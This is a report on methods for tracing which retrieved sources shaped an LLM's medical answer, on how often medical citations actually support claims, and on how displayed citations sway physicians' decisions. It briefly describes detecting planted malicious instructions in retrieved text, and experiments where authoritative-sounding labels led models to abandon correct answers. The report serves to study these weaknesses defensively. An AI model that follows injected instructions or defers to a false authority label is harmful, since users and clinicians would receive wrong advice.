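influence of *s* = log p(answer | all sources) − log p(answer | all sources except *s*)

If the probability of "restart apixaban" is 0.60 with the full prompt and 0.15 without the American passage, the passage's score is log(0.60 / 0.15) = log 4, or about 1.39. A score of zero means removing the source made no difference, and a negative score means the source made the answer less likely.

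Leave-one-out needs *n* + 1 runs for a prompt with *n* sources, so the woman's prompt, with one guideline summary and five patients, would need seven. Each run only scores an existing answer, which is quicker than writing a new one, but the total computing time rises quickly if the software tests every sentence of a long document. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduced that time by reusing calculations for the unchanged start of the prompt, testing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Together these shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that finding the influential text took less time than writing the answer.

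Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also remove one sentence at a time, but they compare the probabilities of every word the model might have written at each point:

influence of *s* = sum over the words of the answer of D(probabilities with *s*, probabilities without *s*)

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than earlier methods at finding the sentence that annotators marked as the right evidence. This partly tests whether a sentence supports the answer, since the model may not have used the marked sentence.

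### ContextCite's random removals

Removing one source at a time cannot show how sources act together. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many at once:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a random selection in which each source has an even chance of staying in the prompt.
3. Calculate the probability *p* of the original answer with only that selection.
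4. Repeat with 32 to 256 different selections.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from the sources present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each *v* is 1 if its source was in the prompt and 0 if not. The weights *w* are the influence scores, and *b* reflects how likely the answer is with no sources. The left side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, to a number that can take any value, as a sum can. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement.

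That assumption saves a lot of work. In one example, 32 selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The woman's prompt has only six sources, so the software could try all 64 possible selections.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to look for malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text, and it ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is less reliable at distinguishing answers that come from the model's memory from those that come from retrieved evidence. In Yu and colleagues' test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.868 at predicting whether the model would follow a conflicting passage. Abbas and colleagues ran it on one model and got 0.507, no better than chance. The two teams used different models, questions and numbers of passages, so the reason for the gap is unclear. A hospital should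 test the method on its own assistant before relying on it.

All of these calculations need the probability of a given answer under different prompts. Open models provide it, but companies usually do not expose it for their most capable models.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, avoid this problem by comparing answers instead of probabilities. Their system, RAGONITE, answers questions about a company's internal documents. It works with closed models, in five steps:

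1. Group pieces of evidence that say nearly the same thing.
2. Remove one group from the prompt.
3. Ask the model to answer again, several times.
4. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original, using embeddings.
5. Repeat for every group.

The score for a group is

influence = 1 − average similarity between the original answer and the new answers

If three new answers have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 to the original, the average is 0.90 and the influence is 0.10. Each repetition requires one new answer per group. With ten pieces of evidence, RAGONITE takes about one second to answer and two to explain, partly because it tests the groups at the same time. The reference answers in its test set average ten words, so explaining a full treatment plan would take longer.

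The repetitions allow for chance variation between answers. Suppose a model recommends withholding apixaban 30% of the time, whether or not the similar patients are in the prompt. A doctor who asks once with them and once without would still see two different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). With 20 answers each way, a gap of up to about 28 percentage points between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

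Even if the software deleted nothing, a new answer would differ slightly from the original, so every group would appear to have some influence, and repetition alone would not fix this. A developer could correct for it by generating extra answers with the full prompt, measuring their average difference from the original, and subtracting that amount from every score.

Measuring similarity with embeddings is a bigger problem in medicine because opposite recommendations can still score as similar. If the answers "restart apixaban" and "withhold apixaban" had a similarity of 0.95, a source that switched the answer from one to the other would get an influence score of only 0.05, while a source that changed only the wording might get 0.15. A clinical version should first sort the answers by recommendation, such as restart, withhold or unclear, and then count how many change category.

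RAGONITE also converts the scores to percentages that add up to 100, using a setting that exaggerates the differences between groups. If three groups have scores of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, a standard conversion gives the top group 38%, but the setting that Saha Roy and colleagues chose gives it 98%. They introduced the setting because nearly equal percentages looked unhelpful to users, but a doctor who read "98%" would reasonably think that the other sources hardly mattered. The percentages would add up to 100 even if the answer had come almost entirely from the model's training.

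### When two sources say the same thing

Deleting sources one at a time fails when they repeat each other. Suppose the American and European guidelines are both in the woman's prompt, and both favour restarting. The invented probabilities are:

| Guidelines in the prompt | Probability of "restart apixaban" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 |
| American only | 0.80 |
| European only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

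Leave-one-out gives each guideline a score of log(0.80 / 0.80), which is zero. A display based on those scores would suggest to the doctor that neither guideline mattered, even though together they raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.80. Removing both together gives the correct joint score of log(0.80 / 0.30), or 0.98.

ContextCite's random removals handle this better because some selections leave out both guidelines. On the scale ContextCite uses, the total change is 2.23. An ordinary linear fit to the four rows gives each guideline a weight of 1.12, so they share the credit equally. The doctor would learn that both contributed but might underestimate the effect of the advice they share. Equal shares also do not mean the model used both. It might have used only the American passage when it was available and the European one when it was not.

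In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how common this failure is in long documents with charts and tables. In one test set, at least 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the marked evidence. Among the questions of this kind that each of four models had answered correctly, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the marked copy but not when they hid every copy. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large. Clinical guidelines probably have the same problem, because they often state a recommendation in a summary and again in the full text.

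RAGONITE's grouping step is designed for this, but grouping the similar patients by treatment decision would be safer than grouping them by whole record. The five patients have much in common because the search chose them for their resemblance to one woman. Software that compares whole records might therefore group a patient who restarted apixaban with one who did not. Deleting that group would remove evidence for both treatments, and the effects of the two removals on the answer could cancel out.

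No grouping of sources can account for what the model learned in training. If it learned the American guideline, the probability might be 0.80 in all four rows, and every deletion method would show no influence. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 53% of the questions correctly with every marked copy hidden, either because it had learned the facts in training or because it could infer them from what remained. Replacing a guideline with an altered version tests whether the model would follow that source if it changed, which matters more to a hospital that updates its guidelines.

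### How often medical citations support their claims

Showing that a source influenced an answer does not show that the citation is accurate. Audits of medical answers have found many citations that do not support the claims they accompany. The best-known audit is SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), which automatically compares each statement with its cited source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes its finding that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

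The two measures differ because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If every response made five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of responses would be fully supported. These models are also now old.

More recent results are not clearly better. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Among Overviews on high-risk questions, 17.6% cited no sources, compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

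Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by physicians' criteria. A model can give correct advice with a poor citation, or accurately repeat a poor source. A doctor therefore cannot treat good citations as a sign that the advice is correct.

Citations to research papers have a similar problem. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, includes an audit of three models' citations. The cited papers almost always existed, but only 4% to 41% fully supported the claim, depending on the model. The judges were language models that read only titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some support in the full papers.

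An assistant that searches a small, trusted collection can do much better, as Lewis and colleagues found with NICE guidelines. Chen and colleagues have not reported how often MED-COPILOT's cited sections support its claims.

One remedy is to require exact quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) proposes checking clinical answers in stages for whether a claim has a citation, whether the quoted words appear in the source, and whether they fully support the claim. Simple text matching can do the second check almost instantly and without error. It would catch a model that misquoted "offer" in a NICE guideline as "consider". The third check still needs judgement, because an exact quotation can omit an important clause, such as one about bleeding risk.

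### How labels sway the model

A source can also influence a model through its label. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In seven of the models, including GPT-5.4, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted it.

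In the five open models, Kumar and Chopra also varied how authoritative the note sounded while keeping the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified source" the most. In most of the eight models, the verified source was also more persuasive than a user who claimed to be an expert. A doctor who says a guideline is out of date might therefore influence the assistant less than the guideline's label does, although Kumar and Chopra did not test this.

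The experiment used trivia and deliberately false notes. Kumar and Chopra cite similar results for medical questions from Joswin and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy fell further when the misleading statement came from someone with greater professional authority. Deference is useful when the source is right, and an assistant that ignored NICE would be worse than one that trusted it too much. But deference also means a developer can change how much the assistant relies on guidelines or similar patients by naming them differently in the prompt. "Official guideline" and "verified patient record" may have quite different effects from "guideline summary" and "possibly similar case".

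A developer could measure how a source's label affects the recommendation by changing only the label and keeping the text the same. If the recommendation changed, part of the source's influence would come from its apparent authority. The doctor would especially need to know this for simulated patients.

### What a clinical interface could truthfully state

Several of these methods are fast enough to use during a consultation, but each justifies only a narrow statement. The examples are invented and assume the woman's six sources:

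| Method | Cost | What the interface could state |
|---|---|---|
| Match quotations to the source | Almost nothing | "These words appear in NICE's guideline." |
| Check support with a language model | One short run per claim | "An automated check found that this passage backs this claim." |
| Leave-one-out, on an open model | Seven scoring runs | "Without Patient 3, this answer would have been much less likely." |
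| ContextCite, on an open model | Up to 64 scoring runs | "Patient 3 had the largest estimated effect on this answer." |
| Repeat the question with a source on and off | 40 new answers | "With the similar patients, 11 of 20 answers recommended restarting. Without them, 18 of 20 did." |
| Replace a source with an altered version | Many answers, before release | "In testing, the assistant followed altered guidelines in 90% of cases." |

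For a tool like MED-COPILOT, the most useful additions would be quotation matching and repeated answers with each source on and off. Both work with closed models, and a doctor can understand the results without knowing the mathematics. The software could generate the 40 answers in parallel while the doctor reads the first one. It would have to use the same prompt and model settings throughout, and count recommendations instead of comparing wording. It should also test each source with the other off, because the effect of one can depend on the other.

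Replacing sources is better suited to testing before release, because an altered guideline is false medical information and using one after release would risk showing a doctor an answer based on it. The results would describe the assistant in general and could go in its labelling.

An interface should not yet mark individual claims as coming from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tried this with their best detector, and at most 45% of its flags were correct. If a missed claim is *c* times as costly as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when

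share of correct flags > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false flag is as harmful as a missed claim, flagging helps only when more than half the flags are correct, and the detector never reached that level. If a missed claim were three times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 25%, but flagging would still bring little or no benefit for five of the six models.

If the model gives the same answer without the guideline, none of these methods would justify labelling that answer "Based on NICE guidance". The label "Guidance supplied to the model" would be accurate without testing, because it means only that the text was in the prompt.

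## How displayed citations change physicians' decisions

A guideline passage shown beside an answer can change a doctor's decision, whether or not it changed what the model wrote. There is no clinician study of MED-COPILOT, so the closest evidence comes from a study of CORA, a dermatology assistant that cites its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them CORA's answer with the texts it cited and let them revise their own. Most physicians did better with CORA. But when CORA was wrong and a cited text seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer usually gave it up.

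### How CORA finds its citations

In CORA, one language model plans the search, retrieves 50 passages and assesses whether they are enough to answer the question. If they are not, it identifies what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A reranker keeps the ten best passages. Another model answers from those ten and lists the ones it used as citations. These citations are self-reported, and Chanda and colleagues did not test whether removing a cited passage would have changed the answer.

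The collection holds 72 European guidelines on skin conditions, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 published case reports. For multiple-choice exam questions, CORA searched the guidelines and the textbook. For a second set of questions, which Chanda and colleagues wrote from case reports published since the start of 2025, it searched the older case reports. They ran five models with and without CORA's retrieval:

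| Model | Gain on exam questions (points) | Correct on new cases, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 77.1% → 80.5% |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 51.3% → 62.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1% → 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5% → 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5% → 60.2% |

These figures cover only the questions for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient: 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions and 437 of 998 case questions. A doctor might find that the assistant performs worse on the remaining questions, which make up more than half of each set.

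The larger gains on new cases are relevant to a tool that retrieves similar patients, because the evidence for those questions consisted of other patients' cases. But those questions also required a written answer and came from reports too recent to be in the models' training data. Either difference could account for some of the gain.

Retrieval barely improved GPT-5's performance on exam questions. GPT-5 was the strongest of the five models, and newer models are stronger still. If retrieval continues to add little to strong models on such questions, the main reason to show sources will be to let doctors check the answers, and how well they check will matter a great deal.

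### What the physicians did

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries took part, all of them working in dermatology and 20 of them with at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 exam questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question went through the same steps:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and up to five cited texts, and marked each text as supporting that answer or not.
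3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could host on its own computers. The instructions told physicians to judge whether a text supported CORA's answer separately from whether they believed the answer. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and physicians never learned which answers were correct.

Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

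| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

So physicians corrected nearly five errors for every right answer they overturned. On that measure alone, CORA looks like a clear success.

### Adopting right advice and resisting wrong advice

An average can improve while doctors become worse at catching the assistant's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues therefore measured appropriate reliance, which means adopting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They used two rates, each limited to cases where the physician's choice could change the outcome:

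adoption rate = wrong first answers changed to CORA's right answer / all cases where the physician started wrong and CORA was right

resistance rate = right first answers kept / all cases where the physician started right and CORA was wrong

The paper calls these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who copied every answer would score 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and one who ignored CORA would score the reverse.

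| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | None did | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

The last column suggests that physicians used some judgement, since they neither copied CORA nor ignored it. The other columns show that this judgement often failed when CORA appeared to have support. Physicians then gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with only 2 of 25 without apparent support.

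When a citation seemed supportive, physicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 77% of the cases where CORA could correct them, and abandoned a right answer in 65% of the cases where it could mislead them. At that point, whether CORA was right made little difference to whether physicians changed their answers.

Chanda and colleagues call this "grounding miscalibration". They suspect the problem comes from texts that cover the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. NICE's passage on anticoagulants would be such a text for the woman with the healed ulcer. It does not address restarting after a bleed, but a busy doctor could easily mark it as supporting "restart apixaban".

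The counts also contain a result that Chanda and colleagues do not dwell on. They imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so a physician who copied it every time would have beaten the 82.6% that physicians achieved by reviewing the evidence. Physicians rejected right advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice 17 times. (The other six overturned answers must have been ones on which CORA had agreed with the physician, and the paper does not explain them.)

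These physicians lost more right answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. This does not mean that physicians should copy its answers. CORA had judged its evidence sufficient for every question in the study, and a doctor's review is meant for cases where that judgement is wrong.

### How far the result goes

Each physician judged whether the citations looked supportive after seeing CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues did not control that judgment. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the texts more generously, which would make the rating a sign of persuasion rather than its cause. Physicians who doubted their own first answer could also have been more likely both to give a generous rating and to change their minds. The data cannot separate these explanations.

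No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and none simply thought again or consulted a textbook. The 11.8-point improvement therefore reflects the combined effect of advice, citations and a second look, and it could have been just as large without the citations.

The figures for wrong advice come from 48 decisions, and a citation seemed to support the advice in only 23 of them. Physicians resisted the advice in 34.8% of those 23 decisions, with a plausible range of 17% to 53%. Even the top of that range is well below the 92% resistance rate when no citation seemed supportive. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

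Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This is reasonable for exam questions with a single accepted answer, if the answer key is correct and current. It would not hold for the woman's doctor, because NICE, the American Heart Association and the European Society of Cardiology differ on her care, and a passage can fully support advice that another body would word more cautiously.

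Two features of the study's design limit how far its results apply to MED-COPILOT. Chanda and colleagues hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text rather than its source. A doctor using a real tool would see "NICE" above the passage, which might well make the advice harder to resist. The physicians also saw no case reports, because CORA searched only guidelines and the textbook for these questions. The study therefore provides no evidence on how doctors weigh a similar patient against a guideline, or how four untreated patients would affect the woman's doctor.

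### Deference without citations

Doctors follow wrong advice even when it comes without a source. This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation and which concerns the FDA.

In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

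*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested language models in the same way. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

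The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average drop, or nearly 29 points for the leading diagnosis. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

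Unlike the CORA study, this trial can show that wrong advice caused the errors, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it. It had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The training clearly did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that citations caused the deference in the CORA study. A more modest reading is that doctors tend to follow automated advice, that weak evidence can make them more cautious, and that evidence that looks good removes that caution.

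### What citations do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect the general public's trust in a chatbot's answers. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

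Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not.

The evidence that even random citations raise trust is thin, although Ding and colleagues also report this effect and Chanda and colleagues repeat it. In the statistical model, citations added 0.39 points, but random ones lost 0.27 of that, which leaves them about 0.13 points ahead of no citations. With this many ratings, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It is better supported that people trusted answers less when the citations were irrelevant, so at least some of them noticed the irrelevance.

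Participants checked a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Those who checked also gave lower ratings in general, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

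Ding and colleagues generated each answer first and then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations had played no part in the answers. Participants still rated the answers more favorably when these citations were shown.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Trust ratings do not show whether people make better decisions. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions directly, again with members of the public. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both or with neither. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with Theta:

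| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column shows the average of participants' accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. These averages are low because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

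Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Only people who saw sources agreed with Theta more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

This seems to contradict the CORA study, but the sources differed. Kim and colleagues took theirs from a commercial AI search engine and found them real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong, so a participant who opened one could often see the mistake. In the CORA study, the harm occurred when a physician read a text and found no conflict. Sources protect people when they expose the error, and a passage that is merely on the same topic may not expose it.

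In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and sources were clicked in only about 26% of the cases where they were available. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and they still got most of these answers wrong. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer participants followed it.

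Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it did not (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues had not introduced the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

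When an assistant's answer is wrong, a fluent, consistent and accurate explanation may be the most misleading kind. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and that explanations full of errors made people perform worse when it was right. Accurate guideline text beside wrong advice can likewise mislead physicians into accepting it, and checking that the quotation matches the source would not prevent this.

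### Highlights and typical cases on X-rays

Chanda and colleagues also cite a radiology experiment, which they describe as a test of heatmaps, but it used boxes. It compared two ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis from a chest X-ray. One put boxes around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. The typical X-ray is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a similar patient, although it shows what a disease usually looks like rather than what happened to someone after treatment.

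The experiment involved 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight X-rays with simulated advice that was wrong on two. Their accuracy was as follows:

| Explanation | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the patient's X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| A typical X-ray of the disease | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. The small difference when it was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted the advice faster when they saw the boxes, whether it was right or wrong.

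Every group saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment does not show whether either kind of explanation was better than none. But when the advice was wrong, physicians who saw a typical X-ray beside the patient's own reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, which gives little reason to expect that showing a comparable case will by itself alert a doctor to a mistake.

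### What clinicians read

Chanda and colleagues required physicians to judge every cited text before moving on. Without this requirement, clinicians read much less. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026, *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*) watched 12 American clinicians think aloud as they worked through two complex cases based on real hospital records. In 86% of these encounters, the clinicians used a language model to look up facts such as doses and contraindications. In 70%, they scanned the answer for a particular word or number instead of reading it through. "I'm not actually reading all of this," said one hospital doctor, who was looking only for confirmation of an existing plan.

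The clinicians also reviewed 14 designs for displaying a recommendation. They preferred tables, cards and graphs that showed all the relevant factors at once, and disliked having to click, zoom or open layers. FDA advises showing the most important information first and making further detail available, but clinicians may not read detail that they have to click to see. Many of the clinicians also rejected percentages. One said that a confidence of 63% did not correspond to any decision a doctor makes. Clinicians might also reject a display such as "11 of 20 answers recommended restarting", even though a count of the model's repeated answers is better evidence than its stated confidence.

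Rahdari and colleagues had 12 participants, so they could describe habits but not measure how common they are. They also did not test whether fuller reading led to better decisions.

### The case for and against displaying evidence

The best argument for displaying evidence is that it gave physicians a useful clue to whether CORA was right. When at least one citation supported CORA's answer, as judged by most raters, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when none did. Among the individual decisions in which only CORA or only the physician was right, there were 93 corrections and 15 lost answers with apparent support, a net gain of 78. Without it, there were 17 corrections and 2 lost answers, a net gain of 15.

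The argument against displayed citations is that they fail as a clue when the doctor most needs one. Chanda and colleagues write that a source meant to enable scrutiny can replace it. The low rates at which other users click and read sources fit that description. In Chanda and colleagues' own study, the physicians did examine the citations, or at least had to rate each one, but their checking gave the wrong result. This is a slightly different problem, and a more worrying one.

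Lack of time may have been part of the reason. The session was planned to last 20 to 30 minutes, which left less than two minutes for each question, including time for the first answer and up to five texts.

Which argument should prevail depends on how often the assistant is right when it and the doctor disagree. Let *q* be that share, leaving out cases where both are wrong. Then

net gain per disagreement = q × adoption rate − (1 − q) × (1 − resistance rate)

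With the rates for apparently supported advice, the gain is positive whenever *q* is above about 46%. In the CORA study *q* was 84%, so physicians gained a good deal by being persuadable. *q* could be far lower for a question that the collection does not really cover, such as restarting apixaban in a search limited to NICE, even though the passage on the screen would look just as relevant. The rates might also change with experience, since doctors who had often noticed an assistant's errors would presumably resist its advice more.

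On balance, the evidence supports showing sources, because they give a doctor the only way to find an error in the advice without leaving the tool. But it does not justify treating a displayed source as a safeguard, or assuming that a doctor who has read it has verified the answer.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested a few ways of presenting advice that might reduce the harm. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists diagnosed most accurately, and relied on the advice more appropriately, when a language model showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is encouraging, but it is in tension with the finding that clinicians skip long explanations when they are free to.

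Kim and colleagues in effect tested showing sources without an explanation. This protected participants best against wrong answers, but they also adopted fewer right answers than when they saw both, and rated the answers as less well justified. If an assistant is highly accurate, the loss could outweigh the benefit. Kim and colleagues also propose placing sources above the explanation and having software highlight contradictions, but tested neither.

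Rahdari and colleagues had five of their 12 participants first write a note to a specialist, summarizing the case and the question, and then give the model that note as the prompt. These five engaged more critically with the answer than the seven who used the model freely, and they checked whether it had taken account of the patient's main problems. Because the two groups were different people and the study did not measure accuracy, the approach needs a proper trial.

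Chanda and colleagues propose three changes to the software but tested none of them. One is a warning when the search finds only weak evidence. CORA already checks for this, but every question in the reader study passed the check, so a warning based on it would not have appeared beside any of the wrong answers. A better measure of weak evidence might make the warning more useful.

They also suggest marking whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. This addresses the problem directly, but it depends on an automatic check of citation support, and such checks can miss even a plain contradiction. Wrongly marking a passage as proof would probably make the problem worse.

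Their remaining proposal is an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. The physicians in the study had already done something similar, since they committed to their own answer and rated every citation before they could revise it. A check would have to require more than a judgement of "supports" or "does not support", and could require the doctor to point to the sentence that rules out the original answer. If the woman's doctor had meant to withhold apixaban and the assistant recommended restarting it, the doctor would search the NICE passage for a sentence about patients who have recently bled from an ulcer and find none.

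## Whether users can detect a source's influence on the answer

Suppose the woman's doctor reads the answer "restart with close monitoring" without knowing which sources were switched on. To detect the influence of the similar patients, the doctor would have to work out from the answer whether they were in the prompt, or what they changed. Given only the guidelines, the assistant might have answered just "restart".

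To detect a source's influence, a doctor has to compare the answer with the one the assistant would have given without that source, which the doctor has never seen. Judging a citation is a different task. The physicians in the CORA study could compare an answer with the cited text because both were on the screen. Detection also differs from trust, because a doctor can trust an answer without knowing what produced it.

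In ordinary use, doctors set MED-COPILOT's switches themselves, so they know which kinds of evidence the model received. To test whether they can detect this from the answers alone, researchers would hide the settings. Doctors who cannot tell whether an answer was written using evidence from similar patients have little basis for saying what that evidence changed.

### How to measure detection

Suppose doctors say "on" for 60% of the answers that the model wrote with the similar patients in its prompt. That means little without knowing how often they also say "on" when the source was off, since someone who always said "on" would score 100%. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

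d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of "on" judgements when the source was on, and the false-alarm rate is the share when it was off. The function *z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here are three invented doctors:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "on" to nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 0 |
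| Detects a little | 60% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Detects well | 85% | 15% | 2.07 |

For the middle row, the calculation is 0.25 − (−0.13) = 0.38, which is weak detection. If the source were on half the time, this doctor would be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect judge might not do much better, because a source does not change every answer. Suppose the assistant recommends restarting apixaban in 11 of 20 answers with the similar patients and 18 of 20 without them. A judge who saw only the recommendation would do best to say the source was "on" whenever the answer was not "restart". That judge would have a hit rate of 45%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d′ of 1.16, but would be right only 67.5% of the time. The wording might offer further clues. A low d′ can mean either that doctors missed an influence or that there was little to detect, so a test has to measure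 the influence separately.

### No direct test so far

Chen and colleagues say users can examine each source's influence because MED-COPILOT's responses "explicitly reflect the chosen evidence context". They did not test this with users, and the clinician research they leave to future work would cover usability, mental effort and effects on workflow. A doctor could find the switches easy to use and still be wrong about how they affected the answer, so that research would also need to measure whether users can detect a source's influence.

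A search of preprints posted since 2025 found no study, clinical or otherwise, that asked people to tell from an AI's answer which source was in its prompt. The search was narrow and did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical research, so such a study may well exist. In a neighbouring field, *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and traditional search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce quite different sources and summaries. It did not involve users and makes no claim about whether they would notice the differences.

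### Shoppers and hidden promotion

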